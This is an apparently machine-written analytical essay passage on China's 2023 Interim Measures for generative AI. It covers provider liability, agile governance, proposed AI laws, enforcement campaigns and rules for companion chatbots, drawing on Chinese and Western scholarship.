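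The company also has duties like a platform's. Article 14 requires it to act on illegal content and on users who break the law, and to report both. The standard adds automatic screening of what users type, published rules for suspending repeat offenders, and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. A company that leaves prohibited content up risks fines and closure of its website under the Cybersecurity Law.

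Zou and Zhang argue that this double burden is justified because the company shapes the output through training. That is convincing when the chatbot gives a banned answer to an ordinary question, but less so when a user has spent an hour tricking it into giving one. Zou and Zhang themselves want users to bear more responsibility.

Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, objects that the Measures rest on ideas developed for an earlier kind of AI, including the idea that a platform is responsible for what happens on it. Now one company often builds the model and another builds the product, and the definition of a provider can cover both without dividing the duties between them.

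Article 9 mainly concerns a company's duties to the regulator, so civil claims are a separate matter. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong Qi (2025) complains that Chinese governance documents do not distinguish providing content from providing a service. For copyright, he would treat AI companies like other online services, which must take "necessary measures" after a valid notice. Those measures could include changing the model if a particular prompt keeps reproducing the same infringing work.

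Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues for modest damages when a chatbot's output violates someone's personal rights, such as the right to reputation. The company's fault is usually negligence, and a false answer in a private conversation tends to reach few people. He suggests the company could send a correction to the users who saw the false answer.

The administrative duties can still matter in a civil court. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan over generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court counted the lack of a complaints channel, risk warnings and labels against the company.

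### Inspections

Article 19 requires a company to explain its training data and algorithms whenever a competent authority inspects its service. The company's main evidence is its collection logs, exam results and test records from before the launch. A company that kept none of these will struggle to show that it took "effective measures".

### Does the text demand the impossible?

Critics argue that the Measures punish companies for something they can't prevent, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce banned content. *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) uses the heading "outcome-based liability" when discussing the rules.

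The usual reply, that the text requires measures rather than results, is right about accuracy and discrimination, where Article 4 requires only "effective measures". Slaughter and May likewise see a move away from prescriptive technical requirements towards more open-ended ones. But Article 4(1) forbids generating content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or falls under its other bans, with no exception for a company that tried hard to prevent it.

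Other parts of the system are more realistic about errors. Article 14 sets out what companies must do when they find illegal content, so the drafters presumably expected some, and the security standard allows a raw model to fail one question in ten. In practice, a company that has passed its tests probably has little to fear from an isolated bad answer if it deals with it quickly.

Passing an assessment under a recommended standard gives a provider no legal guarantee, because an authority can still apply Article 4(1) after an embarrassing answer spreads online. Zou and Zhang propose a "safe harbour", a rule that would exempt providers from liability under set conditions. The Measures contain no such rule, so for political content the provider depends on the regulator's restraint.

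## What the rules show about how China regulates AI

The CAC softened many of the duties in its April draft before publishing the Interim Measures three months later. Supporters of the Chinese approach call this agile governance: regulating a fast-moving technology through quick, limited and revisable rules, made in dialogue with the companies they bind. Other scholars see the Measures as a message to investors, an attempt to slow AI down, or the product of an unresolved conflict between censorship and innovation.

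### Agile governance

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University and a leading advocate of the idea, explained it in an interview with Kaiser Kuo for the podcast *Agile Governance*. In ordinary rulemaking, officials review all the evidence, consult experts and companies, and try to leave no gaps, but AI will have changed by the time they finish. Xue therefore wants regulators to move fast and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. He also wants regulators and companies to stop playing cat and mouse.

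The Interim Measures fit this description fairly well. They cover only services to the public, the CAC changed them after hearing objections, and their title marks them as provisional. Liang Zheng, another Tsinghua scholar, told Gong in August 2023 that they reflected a more flexible approach to a technology with unpredictable effects. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) call the Chinese approach "partner-type" regulation and find elements of it in Britain too. They contrast it with the European Union's "paternalistic" prevention and the American "night-watchman" state.

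The Interim Measures, the best-known of China's AI rules, look less agile when it comes to revision. There is no sign that the CAC has revised the text since July 2023. The system as a whole has still been quite agile, because most of the adjustment has happened in related documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the first set of basic security requirements for generative AI services to 29 February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The government also issued a voluntary framework on AI safety in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. According to Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, it drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies.

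### Chen's work on agile supervision

Chen Tianhao's closest work on the subject is "Regulating Agile Supervision", an article with Xu Wei in the last 2023 issue of the journal *Governance Studies*, which is listed on his Tsinghua University profile. It covers open finance data, the customer records that banks share with other companies so those companies can offer their own services. The English title suggests that agile supervision itself needs rules. An administrative lawyer might well think so, because an agency that can change its demands quickly can also change them arbitrarily. The title doesn't show what limits Chen would set.

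The article is relevant to generative AI only by analogy. Banks and chatbot companies both handle personal data in fast-changing markets, but banks already hold licences, and financial regulators don't have to judge whether a sentence damages the country's image.

Two of Chen's co-written articles from 2024 are about courts. One is "How Can a Proactive Government Accept Judicial Supervision?", and the other, on China's emerging industries, describes the court as a "policy information discoverer". Together with the finance article, they suggest that he is interested in how courts can check an active government and what officials can learn from litigation. They don't show whether he considers the Interim Measures a success.

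### The Model AI Law

The Model AI Law is much closer to the subject, but harder to treat as Chen's own view. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, published in June 2025 by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, has thirty authors. Chen is listed third, but the names after Zhou's are in roughly alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his role. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

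Both versions propose a negative list of AI activities that would need a licence, with a lighter registration process for all other AI activities. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also has provisions on regulators' technical capacity, open-source software and intellectual property.

The negative list would help with the legal problem behind filing, because a statute, unlike a departmental rule, can create a licence. If the list included chatbots, applicants could demand a decision on time and reasons for a refusal. Leaving chatbots off would make it harder for the CAC to run registration as an approval system.

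Version 3.0 adds a safe harbour for generative AI liability, which is especially relevant when it is unclear who or what caused the harm. It also proposes whistleblower protection, user rights, and a "policy adaptability assessment" to check whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. The assessment comes closest to agile governance because it would give regulators a procedure for revising rules, which they now do out of habit.

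Several of the drafters have defended gradual regulation elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI began as local pilots and later became national standards. Its account of finance usefully supplements Chen's analysis.

### A signal to investors

Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Measures give the public very little protection and are mainly a signal to business that the government wants AI to grow. She builds on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that law can change behaviour by giving people information and helping them coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment.

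Zhang argues that this matters especially in China because officials and courts answer to the leadership and enforce vague rules according to current policy. A finished rule is a better guide to that policy than one ministry's speech, since departments with conflicting aims had to agree on it. Investors can also see from changes to the draft whose views prevailed. Zhang cites the E-Commerce Law as a precedent. Its first draft had eight provisions protecting customer data, but later versions dropped most of them after technology companies lobbied, and investors took the lenient result as encouragement.

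The government issued the Measures when it needed to encourage investors. Its campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, and youth unemployment passed 20 per cent in June 2023. Zhang also points out that the state invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies them with data, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. On protection, she finds that the Measures largely repeat existing law and leave hard questions, including copyright, unresolved.

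The strict rules on political content fit her argument, because she expects the government to control information tightly while treating industry leniently. A more serious problem for her argument, which she raises herself, is that interim rules commit the government to little. An investor who remembered 2020 had reason to doubt how long the government would keep encouraging the industry.

### A deliberate slowdown

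Abiri and Huang draw almost the opposite conclusion. They agree with critics that the Measures would slow generative AI in China, but argue that regulators probably intended the slowdown for domestic political reasons. A chatbot can produce endless plausible text on any subject, which threatens a party that depends on controlling public debate.

Abiri and Huang see the rules as part of a familiar pattern. Chinese scholars describe an early "illegal rise" of the internet industry, in which companies tested the limits of the law while the government tolerated or even helped them. The government imposed control later, once companies had pushed those limits far enough. On this view, the leadership followed the same pattern with generative AI but moved to control sooner. Abiri and Huang compare the Politburo's 2023 warning about risks with its 2018 study session on AI, where, they say, Xi Jinping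 did not mention preventing risk. Kawashima read the same 2023 statement as support for industry because it put development first, and the statement is too short to settle which reading is right.

Abiri and Huang welcomed the expected slowdown. They hoped it would ease the international race to build AI with ever fewer safeguards and give other countries time to think about regulation.

Zou and Zhang focus less on motive than on a tension between content security and innovation within the provisions themselves. For example, Article 3 promises room for innovation, while Article 4 makes providers responsible for a long list of forbidden content. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* suggests that control of information comes first and innovation is encouraged within that limit. This explains the text better than reading it as purely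 a policy for growth or purely a way to slow AI down, though companies still have to guess where the limit lies.

### Did the industry slow down?

Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August. It was then among the eight companies and institutions, including ByteDance and SenseTime, that cleared the first round of filing, according to Asian Legal Business. For about five months, many ordinary users in China had no unrestricted access to a Chinese rival to ChatGPT.

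The slowdown did not last. Filings have since passed a thousand, and Chinese models have gained users far beyond China. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Filings are a poor measure of quality, since a customer service bot counts as much as a leading model. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a lasting policy of restraint.

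Abiri and Huang could reply that Chinese AI would have advanced even faster without the rules. Nobody can rule that out, but the international pause they hoped for did not happen.

The growth supports Angela Zhang's argument but doesn't prove it, because Chinese companies also had skilled engineers, large home markets and strong commercial reasons to catch up with American rivals. The exemption for services that aren't offered to the public, which Zhang calls "extremely important", probably helped too, although the law firm DLA Piper warns that "the public" is interpreted very broadly.

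### How strict is enforcement?

Enforcement began before the Measures took effect. After their early warning about ChatGPT, the authorities ordered Apple to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, as Angela Zhang records.

Later cases applied the Measures themselves. In 2024 the cyberspace office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had generated prohibited content. It warned the operator and suspended the writing function for 15 days. The case shows that a local office will use the power to suspend a service over its output.

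The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns. In April 2025 it launched one against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unfiled services. By June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The total doesn't separate operators that were formally penalized from those that only lost an app store listing. Angela Zhang explains that Chinese authorities use such campaigns to break through bureaucratic routine, and that companies hurry to comply once one begins. Enforcement can therefore be light for months and then suddenly harsh, so it is misleading to call it simply "strict" or "lenient".

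The penalties have also grown. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to deal with prohibited content, a hundred times the maximum in the April draft of the Measures. A new article on AI promises support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It writes the pairing of development and security into national law and gives regulators a firmer basis for future AI rules.

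### Protection for users

The 2026 rules on human-like AI services are the best evidence against the view that Chinese AI law does little to protect the public. These services include companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Regulators issued the final rules in April 2026.

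Rules against emotional dependence offer little to investors, since companion apps earn money from long and frequent use. They also go well beyond the Interim Measures, which address over-reliance only among minors. These newer rules suggest that Chinese regulators care about more than growth once a particular harm becomes visible. They don't show that Angela Zhang misread the 2023 rules, which were the ones she was writing about. She predicted that the government would act decisively against clear dangers, but worried about harms that might become visible too late.

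The companion rules support the agile reading. Regulators again took a narrow subject, consulted on a draft and issued an interim text in about four months. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) describes this pattern as a series of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems. She also supported the softer approach in 2023, in an article arguing that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity.

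### The price of speed

Liu Quan (2022) explains in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* that "inclusive and prudent" regulation has a clear place in Chinese law. A State Council regulation has required it for new technologies and industries since January 2020. Liu supports the principle but warns that its flexibility can leave companies unsure what regulators will do. A company planning several years ahead may prefer a strict but stable rule to a lenient one that could change suddenly.

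The campaign against technology companies began within a year of that regulation taking effect. Kuo asked Xue whether the crackdown was a failure of agile governance or another kind of agility. Angela Zhang had already titled her 2022 study of the episode "Agility Over Stability". Regulators softened the chatbot rules quickly in 2023, but they had turned on the platforms with the same speed three years earlier, so their agility is reassuring only if something limits the direction in which they can move.

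Liu suggests opening up decision-making, testing rules through experiments, tolerating honest mistakes by companies and officials, and supervising regulators more closely. The drafting of the Interim Measures was only partly open, since the CAC never explained which comments it accepted. The Measures also offer little tolerance for honest mistakes because they contain no safe harbour.

The number of separate rules adds to the uncertainty. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that China's scattered provisions on AI leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. A company offering a companion chatbot, for instance, has to read the Interim Measures together with the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, labelling and human-like services, and comply with all of them, even if each is narrow and sensible.

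### The missing AI law

Wang Yi's remedy is a single AI statute built around public trust. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first Model AI Law that August. Progress since then has been slow. The State Council's 2024 plan still listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for AI's healthy development. In June 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, representatives from the National People's Congress proposed an AI law with a system for classifying risks and clearer duties at each stage of a product's life, but such proposals do not commit the government to a bill.

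By June 2026, opinion had shifted somewhat. *中國人工智能立法* assumes that drafting of an AI law will go ahead and warns against building it around a list of risks, because AI systems differ so much in what they can do and where people use them.

Others would rather wait, including Yao Xu, who argued in a May 2026 piece for Fudan University that a hurried law may fall behind the technology and achieve little. He recommends moving quickly in small steps, and points to the European Union, which proposed relaxing some of its limits on training data in 2025, soon after adopting its AI Act. The example is fair, but it also shows that legislators can revise a statute.

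A general law could coexist with the narrow rules. It could set out who may approve a model, how long they may take and how a company can challenge the result, while ministries kept the technical requirements up to date. The Model AI Law takes a similar approach, combining licensing, registration and regular reassessment. A general law would leave the CAC with less freedom, which may be one reason progress toward one has been so slow.
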